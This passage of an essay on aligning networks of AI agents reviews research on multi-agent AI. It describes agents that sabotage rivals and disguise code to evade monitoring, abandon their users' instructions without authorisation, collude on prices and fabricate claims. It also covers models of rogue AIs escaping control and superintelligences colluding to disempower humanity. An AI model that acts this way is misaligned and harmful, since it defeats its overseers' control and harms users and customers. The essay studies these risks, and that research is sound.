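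The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a single agent to a network. A single superintelligent agent running the reservoir for the three towns would face the same three rankings and the same circle. The conflict is among the people, and the agent could avoid it only by serving one town and ignoring the others.

### Pooling can magnify a shared error

Voting looks more promising when a question has a correct answer, such as whether a dam is about to fail. Condorcet's jury theorem, which explained the success of Miller's imaginary student, then applies. If n members, with n odd, judge independently and each is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

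P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. With eleven members who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. If they are each right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time, so the group does worse than any of its members. Adding members brings this second group closer to being wrong every time. Majority voting magnifies whatever tendency the members share, including a shared tendency to miss a certain kind of danger.

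Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. Agents that run on the same model share far more than human jurors do. If eleven agents always gave the same answer, and each was right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote would also be right 60 per cent of the time.

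A less extreme case shows how shared causes limit a large group. Suppose that 70 per cent of cases are ordinary, and each agent judges these correctly 75 per cent of the time. The other 30 per cent contain misleading evidence that all the agents see, and each agent judges these correctly only 25 per cent of the time. Each agent is still right in 60 per cent of cases overall (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60). But a majority of eleven is right in about 69 per cent of cases, rather than the 75 per cent it would reach if the agents' errors were independent. Adding more agents never raises the figure above 70 per cent, because a very large group gets nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

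The jury theorem also doesn't apply to questions that have no correct answer independent of the vote. A network could rely on it when estimating how much water the farms need, but not when deciding whether the farms matter more than the river, unless that question also has such an answer.

### Is alignment the wrong concept for a network?

Some critics think that "aligned" is the wrong word for most collectives. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

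1. Alignment is a fit between a system's goals and what certain people want.
2. Only something that has goals can therefore be aligned or misaligned.
3. A network of agents with different owners usually has no goals of its own.
4. Such a network is therefore neither aligned nor misaligned, and the real question is how to govern it.

*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) offers evidence on the third premise. In its experiments, a hierarchy began to form among the agents, although "No agent was aligned toward dominance". The paper attributes this pattern to the interaction between the agents, not to any one of them.

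Trivedi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through game theory. Developers usually train a system as though the world had fixed rules. They assume that P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the system takes action a, doesn't depend on π, the system's policy for choosing actions. After release, other people and programs adapt to the policy, so the probability becomes P_π(s′ | s, a). As a result, a pattern disappears sooner when the system exploits it more heavily. Suppose a booking system learns from old records that requests sent at noon get a table 80 per cent of the time. It sends all its requests at noon, its rivals copy it, and the figure drops to 30 per cent.

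Good performance then depends on which equilibrium the agents reach, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. There may be several equilibria, some much worse than others, like the old file format on which two agents with the same goal could get stuck. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask not only what humans want, but also which arrangements will last once everyone has adapted and how a society can select the good ones. They call this selection process "cooperation" and treat it as a different problem from alignment.

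In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that collective alignment "shifts rather than eliminates the problem", without relying on the claim that networks lack goals. If aligned members don't guarantee an aligned group, people have to align the group separately. But the group then interacts with other groups, institutions and changing incentives, so its alignment doesn't guarantee a good result for society either, and the work has to start again at each level. Großmann still regards alignment as a useful form of risk control, but not as a property that anyone can verify once and then rely on.

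The second premise is the easiest to reject, because outcome alignment doesn't require a bearer of goals. We can judge a network by its results, just as engineers call a road junction dangerous without supposing that it has goals. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* shows that even misalignment between goals doesn't require a single bearer, because it scores the conflict across a large and varied population. A simple score of this kind would be the chance that two members picked at random have incompatible goals. It would be 50 per cent in a very large population split evenly between two incompatible goals, and 18 per cent in one split nine to one. But a high score wouldn't prove that the outcomes were bad, since buyers and sellers have conflicting goals in a market that serves both.

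Großmann has a serious objection to judging alignment by outcomes, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. Calling a system misaligned whenever something goes wrong explains nothing. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later did severe harm to society, judging by outcomes would make that system misaligned, however innocent its work had looked at the time. Courts avoid this mistake in negligence cases by asking what people could have known when they acted.

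A definition of outcome alignment can follow the courts. The people concerned choose a period and a set S of acceptable outcomes in advance, along with a tolerable risk ε. The network is aligned for them if

Pr(outcome in S, given what people could know at the start) ≥ 1 − ε.

For the hospitals, S might contain every year in which generators went where the most lives depended on them. A single bad or lucky year wouldn't show whether the network was aligned.

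This removes the problem of hindsight, but the probability will be very hard to estimate for a network more capable than the people assessing it. The network may also change what people want, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". For example, it could meet its users' standards by persuading them to expect less. Fixing S in advance prevents this, but it would also bind people to standards they might later have good reasons to give up.

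The dispute is partly about words, since the network a critic calls "well-governed" may be the one a defender calls "outcome-aligned". But the critics are right about the practical question of where to look for a remedy. Making the two bidders even more faithful would save nobody, while an organiser who allocated the generator by the number of patients on life support would save eight lives without changing either agent.

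Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that many interacting systems have more ways to fail than one well-aligned system. They reply that the single system would also operate among people, institutions and other algorithms that respond to it, so building it would only postpone the problem. That seems right for any system with rivals, but these responses would be less of a threat to a singleton powerful enough to override them all. Trivedi and colleagues would object that such control is illegitimate because it leaves people unable to contest decisions that shape their lives.

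### Fair processes as the target

If someone has to choose the set of acceptable outcomes, we need to know who will choose and how. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished several possible targets for alignment, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Gabriel argued that theorists need to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than the true moral principles.

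In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) developed this into an account of alignment based on fair processes. They reject two popular targets, the user's intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless", because neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties, and neither justifies the system's conduct to all of them. They argue that a system should instead be aligned with the principles that a fair process produces. The two bidding agents followed their users' intentions perfectly, but on this account that was not enough, because nobody had justified the auction's rule to North's patients.

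*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested one such process, the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing which position in society they will occupy. Across five studies with 2,508 participants, people behind the veil more often chose principles for AI that gave priority to the worst-off, and more often endorsed their choice on reflection. The difference came from greater attention to fairness, not from politics or attitudes to risk. Hospital managers who didn't know whether they would be running North or South might well choose to allocate generators by need.

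Existing institutions could supply the process instead. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) looks to the law, which has legitimate ways to make rules and settle disputes among people who disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* uses the example of unelected public health officials. People have reason to accept their decisions if democratic bodies oversee the office and the officials can give reasons that those affected can challenge. *Societal and technological progress* drops the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics and treats lasting disagreement as normal. It proposes many centres of governance, with rules that vary between communities.

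A fair process for a network has to specify whose preferences count. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) recommends judging a group decision by whether every agent's preferences had equal influence on it. That works if each agent represents one person. But if a company runs 1,000 agents and a patient has one, this rule gives the company 1,000 times the patient's influence.

Großmann finds the fair-process account more plausible than a search for the correct values, but objects that it only replaces one hard problem with another, defining a fair process. The exchange may still be worthwhile, because people who will never agree about religion or justice often accept the same courts and elections, and because a process, unlike a fixed list of values, can include a way to correct its own mistakes.

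LaCroix makes the harder objection to answer, which is that a fair process deals with conflict among principals but not with poor proxies for what they want or with missing information. Suppose every hospital agrees to allocate generators by need, which the network measures by the number of patients in each hospital's records. If North's records are out of date, its patients may die under a rule that everyone accepted. A single agent serving all the hospitals could make the same mistake, but its developer would have only one system to inspect and correct. In a network, the faulty record, the allocation rule and the agent that applies it may belong to three different organisations, none of which can see the whole error.

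## Whether aligned members make an aligned group

The generator auction went badly because the two agents served different hospitals. A team with one client and one task might do better, since its members would not be competing and could check each other's work. Alignment "composes" if well-behaved agents reliably form well-behaved teams. Researchers can test this by giving the same job to one instance of a model and to a team of instances.

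### Consultancies and software teams

Shen and colleagues ran this test on 12 tasks. Ten of them involved writing a business proposal for a client who could make more money by harming people. Each scenario was based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The team was an AI consultancy. Its managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and its communication director wrote the final proposal. The single instance received the same request with a list of roles, and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing.

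Seven AI models from different developers graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on two scales. Plans scored higher on the business scale if they were specific, original and would quickly make or save the client money. The ethics scale had eight criteria, including discrimination, privacy and cruelty, adapted from the constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. A low ethics score therefore means Claude departed from its developer's standard, which may not be the right moral standard.

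In one scenario, a bank wants 25 per cent more profit from consumer loans and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who refinance repeatedly and pay late fees. A single instance of Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, refused to target these customers and proposed fairer loans and financial education. Its proposal scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. A team of Opus 4.1 instances proposed finding areas where households earned less than $45,000, selling loans there with 18-month refinancing cycles, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. The team's proposal scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

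Across the ten scenarios, the single instance scored 2.92 points higher than the team on ethics. Some of this gap came from refusals, which received nearly full marks and were more common when the model worked alone. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written each one. They judged what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single instances an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. The AI graders had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42, a somewhat larger gap in the same direction. Only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how much the raters would have agreed.

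The other two tasks were software projects that needed no graders. In one, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them. In the other, it had to recommend 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. On average over 50 runs of each task, the teams saved more money and gained more views than the single instances, but also missed more cases of sepsis and recommended more misinformation.

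### How the teams lost their constraints

Transcripts of the teams' work point to two causes. One is that a manager splits the job into narrow subtasks and leaves out constraints that apply to the whole, whereas a single instance saw the full request. Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns, but an agent that only had to search the web or project revenue usually did the task without considering what the work was for.

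One run of the news task shows how far this can go. A team member wrote documentation saying that the system should minimise misinformation. Another member wrote the code, which ranked articles by

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence.

The team's program put the articles most likely to be false at the top. Its formula gives an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8 a priority of 0.87, but one with scores of 0.1 and 0.8 only 0.31. The team's recommendations were 88 per cent misinformation and attracted 4.1 million views. A single instance multiplied each article's expected popularity by (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk), which lowers the ranking of articles likely to be false. Its recommendations were 20 per cent misinformation and attracted 2.7 million views. The team's formula looks more like a mistake than a decision to sacrifice accuracy for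 views, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that poor coordination can cause failures of alignment.

The other cause is that objectors had little influence. In the consultancies, agents focused on their own subtasks ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. The agent that collected everyone's contributions heard mostly from those who had gone along with the plan. This helps explain why teams refused less often than single agents. If ten agents each independently have a 60 per cent chance of refusing a job, the chance that all ten refuse is only about 0.6 per cent, and any who don't refuse can finish the proposal.

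Software teams had a formal approval step, but it often failed too. In one run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues found that adding reviews alone did not close the gap. They suggest that a reviewer may make matters worse, because each agent can assume that ethics is someone else's job.

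Shen and colleagues found that a team's structure had little effect on its ethics scores. They sampled 90 consultancies with between 3 and 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and others with none, and varied the roles and who could email whom. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics did affect the scores. In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight agents all scored about 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics, against about 0.95 for one agent.

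### Models with a smaller gap or none

The results vary much more across models. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested for safety in agentic work. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single instances on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten consultancy scenarios | 0.48 | 0.05 |
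| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, single instances of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 scored about the same, so nearly all the improvement was in the teams. In the news task, both single instances and teams improved by about 0.21, so the gap between them didn't change. Although the consultancy teams improved on average, a few Opus 4.5 teams still wrote very unethical proposals about a car plant and an election.

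Of the other three models, Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap similar to Opus 4.1's, but the two OpenAI models did not clearly have one. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams. Teams of GPT-5 mini often couldn't send emails in the right format, so they did worse at business than the model did alone. Claude's constitution is also an odd standard for OpenAI's models, so Shen and colleagues graded them again using OpenAI's published specification. They found gaps in only some scenarios, including a 1.4-point gap for the bank loans.

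Shen and colleagues accept that "not all AI organizations are less ethical" than a single agent. Their results still refute the idea that aligned members always make an aligned group, since one clear counterexample is enough to refute it. But the results don't provide a reliable estimate of how often aligned members fail to make an aligned group, particularly for the models of late 2026, which are much more capable than any of the five they tested.

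Later studies cover newer models but have different designs. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes simulated markets in which agents traded by email for separate owners. About 13 per cent of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats, although nobody had tried to provoke such messages, and better-performing models were no less likely to send them. But every agent in these markets dealt with other agents, so the study can't show whether the same models would have behaved better alone.

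### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which the members of a group had good reason to clash. Three instances of the same model shared a machine, and each had to translate the same Python program into a different language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated this 120 times for each model.

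All the models tested soon treated the others' interference as deliberate and turned to sabotage. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code that appeared to come from another agent. One instance planned to disguise its Rust program as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would leave it alone.

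Outcomes varied greatly by model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or were still going after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. In many of the peaceful endings, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide. But greater capability didn't consistently make the models more peaceful, and the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace.

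Even when agents resolve a conflict, the result may not be what their users want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest for the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then gave up the task their users had set. This was a sensible way to resolve the conflict if all three users would have accepted a contest. Otherwise, the agents resolved it by abandoning their instructions without authorisation.

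The bidders in the generator auction served their hospitals faithfully, but the coding agents did things that few users would want even from a single agent. They had behaved well in individual tests but not in a setting with rivals, so we could say that they were never fully aligned. That reading preserves the principle that aligned members make an aligned group, but it means that a developer would have to test an agent in the groups it will join to establish that it is aligned.

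In some of Anthropic's other experiments, groups of agents failed without being hostile. Agents that shared a job queue all checked it so often, up to 30 times a second, that they overwhelmed it. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Each agent had a reasonable aim, but they all responded in the same way. In another experiment, between three and eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny on a public board. Such agents would cheat customers even if their owners were pleased with them.

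Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game together. Agents running older models kept proposing conflicting changes and then abandoning them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this mostly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and got most of their changes accepted. Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor individual alignment naturally produces coordination.

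### Conformity and private channels

The conformity that can turn a whole population against its model's own leaning has a simple mathematical form. In the simulations in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, one agent at a time saw the opinions of all the others and chose between two options, A and B. Let m be the lead of A over B, which runs from −1 when everyone holds B to 1 when everyone holds A. The chance that the agent chooses A closely follows

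P(A) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here β is the strength of conformity, h is the model's own leaning towards A, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

Suppose that β is 2 and that 90 per cent of the agents hold B, so m is −0.8. If the model leans slightly towards A, with h at 0.1, each agent asked will choose A only about 6 per cent of the time. This is less than A's current share of 10 per cent, so A's share falls further. In an evenly divided group, the same agents would choose A about 60 per cent of the time. With a stronger leaning, such as 0.5, they would choose A about 23 per cent of the time against the same 90 per cent majority, and A would recover.

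For more than 60 per cent of about 100 pairs of opinions, a group of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck in the opinion it would not otherwise have reached. A temporary attack can also leave a group stuck in this way. On one question, 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined a group of 50, and the group adopted a new opinion and kept it after they left. In some cases, fewer than one such agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough.

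The agents in these simulations had no memory, saw no arguments, and gave one-line answers with little or no reasoning. Real teams have more information, so they may conform less. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that giving agents a stronger persona or asking them to reflect shows promise in reducing conformity. But conformity can still occur in richer settings. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an OpenAI agent that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue a real cyberattack on the company Hugging Face.

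The size of a group can also affect what it chooses. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) rewarded pairs of agents from a larger group for choosing the same word. When the options were "straight" and "gay", Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Neither choice is more aligned than the other, and the researchers say that their measure doesn't directly correspond to a conflict with human values. Still, the result suggests that a developer who tests a group of four may learn little about how a group of six will behave.

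In the AI Village, a less controlled project, agents from several developers work together on open-ended goals. Kozobarich describes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* how the agents offered charities a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents treated it as a sign of approval, recorded it in their memories and kept exaggerating the claim. Eventually they told other people that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million people. Each agent could build on what the group already accepted, so none had to invent the whole story.

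*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a private channel leads agents to favour each other. Groups of agents had to transfer hospital patients, share out software jobs or schedule meetings for the benefit of the whole group. The researchers let two of the agents communicate privately, without suggesting that they use the channel against the others. They measured each agent's regret, which is how much more reward it could have gained by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If the pair's average regret is 0.1 and everyone else's is 0.3, the pair has an advantage of 0.2.

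The channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of 19 models. That count alone is weak evidence, because if the channel made no difference and each model had an even chance of showing an increase, 11 or more would do so about one time in three. The channel had little effect on the result for the whole group. In an example from the paper, one agent privately tells another which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague might. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra way to communicate. When they told the pair to maximise its own reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, so private channels clearly help agents that already aim to collude, but there is much less evidence that the channels give agents that aim.

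### Harder to align, or never trained as groups?

Aligned members sometimes form a misaligned group, but this doesn't show that groups are harder to align than single agents. Developers have put far more work into aligning single models, and Shen and colleagues call for comparable methods for teams. Groups may fail now because so little of this work has been done for them.

The differences between models partly support this explanation. When Shen and colleagues switched to Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed on average in 11 of the 12 tasks, though it stayed as large as before in the news task. Mythos 5 also made peace far more often than the older models. If failure were built into groups, a new model would not help so much. But neither study identifies what made the newer models better.

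Some of the difficulty seems to come from dividing the work. A manager can repeat a known rule, such as a ban on selecting customers by income, in every subtask. This is harder when the steps are harmful only in combination. Chidichimo (2026) points out in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* that messages that are each harmless can together lead an agent to break a rule. One remedy is an agent that sees everything and can veto the result. That might work well, but it makes the team more like a single agent, because the team's safety again depends on one decision-maker.

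Telling agents to listen to objectors also carries a risk, because a team that always gave way to a lone objector would be easy for a liar to manipulate. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent relied on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Sonnet models chose the right route as little as 62 per cent of the time when the scout lied often, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. But the team would repeat the consultancies' mistake if it never gave way to a lone objector. Its members need to learn whom to trust and when, which is harder than becoming more trusting or more sceptical in general.

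Adding more well-behaved members may not be enough either. In Shen and colleagues' consultancies, a larger share of agents with benign instructions improved ethics scores. But *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports that, in simulations in 16 languages, a larger share of agents with safety instructions reduced harmful group behaviour in eight languages and increased it in the other eight. These agents were prompted to be safe, so the result may not apply to models trained to be safe.

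None of these studies compares a single agent with an equally capable group, as a fair test would require. In Shen and colleagues' loan scenario, single instances averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while teams averaged 0.8 and 0.35. Almost no single-agent proposals were as profitable as the teams', so we can't tell whether a single agent that tried as hard to make money would have been more ethical than the teams. Comparing only equally profitable proposals would not solve this, because an agent can score low on business when it is unwilling to pursue profit as well as when it is unable to. It would be better to adjust the time and computing power until both systems did equally well on tasks where profit harmed nobody, and then give them the tasks where profit and ethics conflict.

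The tasks should also be too large for the single agent to consider all at once. Its main advantage in these experiments was that it could see the whole problem, and it may lose that advantage on larger tasks. Agents in the AI Village have to condense their memories regularly, and Kozobarich found that the summaries often kept a conclusion but lost the doubts about it. A single agent that works for months could lose an ethical constraint when it condenses its memory, much as a manager can leave one out of a subtask.

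Both systems should receive the same amount of safety training in the form in which people will use them, and then face unfamiliar tasks. A developer could do this for a team it owns, but it would be much harder for an open market of agents. If any of ten models could fill each of five roles, there would be 100,000 (10⁵) possible teams, before counting differences in instructions and tools. No developer controls all the members or can retrain them together. This lack of joint training is part of what makes such a market harder to align, and better training methods alone would not remove it.

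## Whether many agents check one another or collude

A group with some misaligned members can still be safe if the other members stop them. Many supporters of distributed superintelligence rely on this possibility, because it would let people use AI systems that nobody knows how to align perfectly. The argument has three premises:

- Power: no member can overpower the rest.
- Resistance: the other members notice when one turns harmful, and they act against it.
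- Independence: members go wrong for separate reasons, so few of them turn harmful at once.

If all three hold, a harmful member will usually face a stronger group that wants to stop it.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein support this conclusion with a thought experiment. Suppose that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one AGI defeats all its rivals, the winner has a 90 per cent chance of being misaligned. If a large population survives, about a tenth of its members will be aligned. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long war among AI systems could kill people as bystanders, but tentatively conclude that many superintelligences would be safer than one.

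In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel compares a decentralised network to an immune system, with thousands of independent observers looking for faults and quickly sharing repairs. He argues that a stolen copy of the software would fall behind because it would lack the rest of the network. Goertzel is building such a network and presents it as the safest option, so he is partly arguing for his own project.

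### Five agents and the number needed for disaster

A small model shows how much depends on the premises. Suppose that five agents each have a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. If one misaligned agent is enough to cause a disaster, people are safe only when all five are aligned, so the risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If a disaster takes at least three misaligned agents, the risk is

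C(5, 3) × 0.1³ × 0.9² + C(5, 4) × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 per cent.

Both figures assume that each agent's alignment is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that half the time the five agents are either all misaligned or all aligned, perhaps because a flaw in their common training would affect them all. In those cases, the chance that all five are misaligned is 10 per cent. If a disaster requires three misaligned agents, the risk is now ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.0086, or about 5.4 per cent.

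| Misaligned agents needed for a disaster | Risk if the agents are independent | Risk if they share one fate half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 25% |
| Two | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| Three | 0.9% | 5.4% |

If each agent has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, a single agent is safer than five when any one of them could cause a disaster, and more dangerous when it would take three misaligned agents. If it would take two, the risks are about the same.

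Correlation makes a disaster about six times as likely if it takes three misaligned agents, but less likely if it takes only one, because misaligned agents then tend to occur together in fewer cases. Adding agents doesn't remove this shared risk. With 50 independent agents, the chance that more than half are misaligned is practically zero. If half the time the 50 are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance is still 5 per cent.

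The number of agents needed to cause a disaster depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence. A lone attacker may achieve little if defenders can detect an intrusion and repair the damage, but one that releases an engineered virus may do irreversible harm before anyone responds. Goertzel concedes that no design makes safety easy in such cases, and that a system a tenth as intelligent as the main network might be enough to help someone create a biological weapon.

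Technology can change this balance. Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, advocates defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence. His *d/acc* (2025) describes how defensive, decentralised and democratic technologies could spread AI's power across society. In the five-agent model, better defences would raise the number of misaligned agents needed for a disaster. Decentralisation without better defences could create more agents that can each cause one.

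Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models a similar danger among the people who might hold power after rapid progress in AI. Forethought guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million powerholders would be "destroyers", who would ruin everything if they could. If one destroyer were enough to ruin everything, adding powerholders would improve the future only up to about 10,000 of them. For example, if one in a million were a destroyer, 10,000 powerholders would include at least one about 1 per cent of the time, and a million would do so about 63 per cent of the time. Forethought thinks it unlikely that one actor could do this much damage, because the others would probably see the danger and take precautions.

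Plurality helps in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment only if a minority of aligned systems can protect people from the rest. In the five-agent model, if each agent has a 90 per cent chance of being misaligned, at least three will be misaligned 99 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 90 per cent risk from a single agent. If one aligned agent were enough to protect people, they would be safe 41 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a single agent.

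### Could one member overpower the others?

The agents so far have been equally powerful. quevivasbien, in *“Redundant” AI alignment*, a blog post, allows their capabilities to differ. A rogue AI escapes control if its capability is at least as great as the combined strength of the AIs that try to stop it. If M of them work together, their strength is

a × M⁻ᶜ × (the sum of their capabilities).

Here c measures how much the agents lose by having to work together. It is 0 if they cooperate perfectly, and at 1 or above they gain nothing by cooperating. The number a is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching an escapee.

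Suppose a rogue AI has a capability of 10 and each of the four others has a capability of 4. If the four cooperate perfectly (c = 1) and a = 1, their combined strength is 16 and they stop the rogue AI. If c is 0.5 and a is still 1, their strength is only 8 and it escapes. It also escapes if c = 1 but a = 0.5.

If the AIs can't cooperate at all, and escape is no easier than capture, only the most capable one can get away. Adding more AIs then gives no protection, and it makes matters worse if more capable systems are more likely to go rogue.

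The post also reports simulations in which each AI had an average 5 per cent chance of going rogue. Early on, when capabilities were fairly similar, the chance of catastrophe with ten AIs was at or below 15 per cent in 95 per cent of cases, and with 200 it fell to about 1 per cent. After capabilities had spread out, the chance of catastrophe was still quite likely to exceed 10 per cent, even with 200 AIs. The spread grows because each improvement multiplies an AI's capability, so the leaders pull further ahead. These results depend on guesses about every input, and quevivasbien acknowledges that the model leaves out correlated capabilities and rogue AIs that help each other.

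Timing matters as well. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own model, the first AGI can permanently disable the second if

attack time < lag + defence time.

The lag is how far the second AGI's development is behind the first's. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. If the second AGI is 15 days behind, its defence will be ready on day 25 and it will survive, but if it is 25 days behind, its defence will be five days too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attacks may well take less time than defences, and less time than the lag. Either would be enough to leave the first AGI in sole control. They prefer a world with many superintelligences, but their model gives reasons to doubt that it would last.

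### Can designers prevent collusion?

Even a balance of power is no protection if the members side with each other. Drexler, who proposed the AI services model, argues that designers can prevent this without first solving alignment. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, proposes dividing large tasks among separate systems. Some AI models compete to propose plans and others compete to criticise them. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and further systems check the budget, the milestones and compliance with the law. Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion harder:

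- Many systems have to take part.
- The plot fails if even one of them defects.
- The systems have different histories, and some have opposed objectives.
- They can communicate only through a few controlled channels.
- They make one-off decisions and can observe little of what the others do.
- They don't share knowledge of their strategic situation.

These conditions are often good engineering anyway. For example, a company that wants reliable answers has reason to ask several different models and have others check for mistakes.

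Adding agents makes a shared deception harder to keep secret only if the agents don't all behave the same way. Suppose that 20 systems must all keep a deception secret, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing it. The chance that the deception stays secret is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If the 20 are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 95 per cent, the same as for one system.

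The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of Drexler's argument. He thought it arrogant to assume that people could make 20 systems much smarter than themselves betray one another when all the systems would do better by cooperating. He argued that the systems could predict each other's reasoning well enough to cooperate only with those that would cooperate in return. People couldn't predict the systems in this way, so the agreement would exclude them. Yudkowsky added that AI systems built to catch each other's lies would have to become good at thinking about deception.

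Superintelligences with different goals can share an interest in disempowering humanity, even if each wants the world's resources for itself. Two systems might each value full control of the future at 1 and being shut down at 0. If they disempower humanity together and then toss a coin for control, each has an expected value of 0.5. Each will prefer this to serving people loyally unless people can offer it something worth more than 0.5, or the plot is likely enough to fail. Giving the systems exactly opposite goals would remove their reason to cooperate, but Yudkowsky doubts that developers can control goals so precisely with current training methods.

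Drexler answered that general claims about clever entities are not enough to dismiss a promising approach. He also rejected the picture of superintelligence as a set of minds with their own plans. A system that answers one question at a time and remembers nothing has few opportunities to keep a bargain. This is a good reply for the question-answering systems in Drexler's proposal, but it is less convincing for agents that work for weeks, remember what others did and can change their surroundings, because such agents may be able to undo the conditions meant to keep them apart.

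### Collusion on prices without an agreement

Agents can collude without being superintelligent or exchanging messages. In 2020, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published simulations of markets in which simple programs set prices, each learning by trial and error which prices brought its own firm the most profit. The programs regularly learned to charge more than they would have under competition, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude. If one cut its price, the others responded with a temporary price war and then gradually returned to high prices. With three or four firms instead of two, the extra profit shrank but did not disappear.

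A simple example shows why repetition matters. Two sellers each earn 10 a round if both charge a high price. A seller that undercuts the other earns 16 once, but then both earn 4 in every later round. Suppose that each round is worth δ times as much to them as the round before. Keeping prices high is at least as good as undercutting if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 4δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is 0.5 or more. If there is only one round, undercutting always pays better. Drexler's preference for one-off decisions would therefore prevent this kind of collusion, but a real market can't easily adopt it, because sellers return every day and customers need to see their prices.

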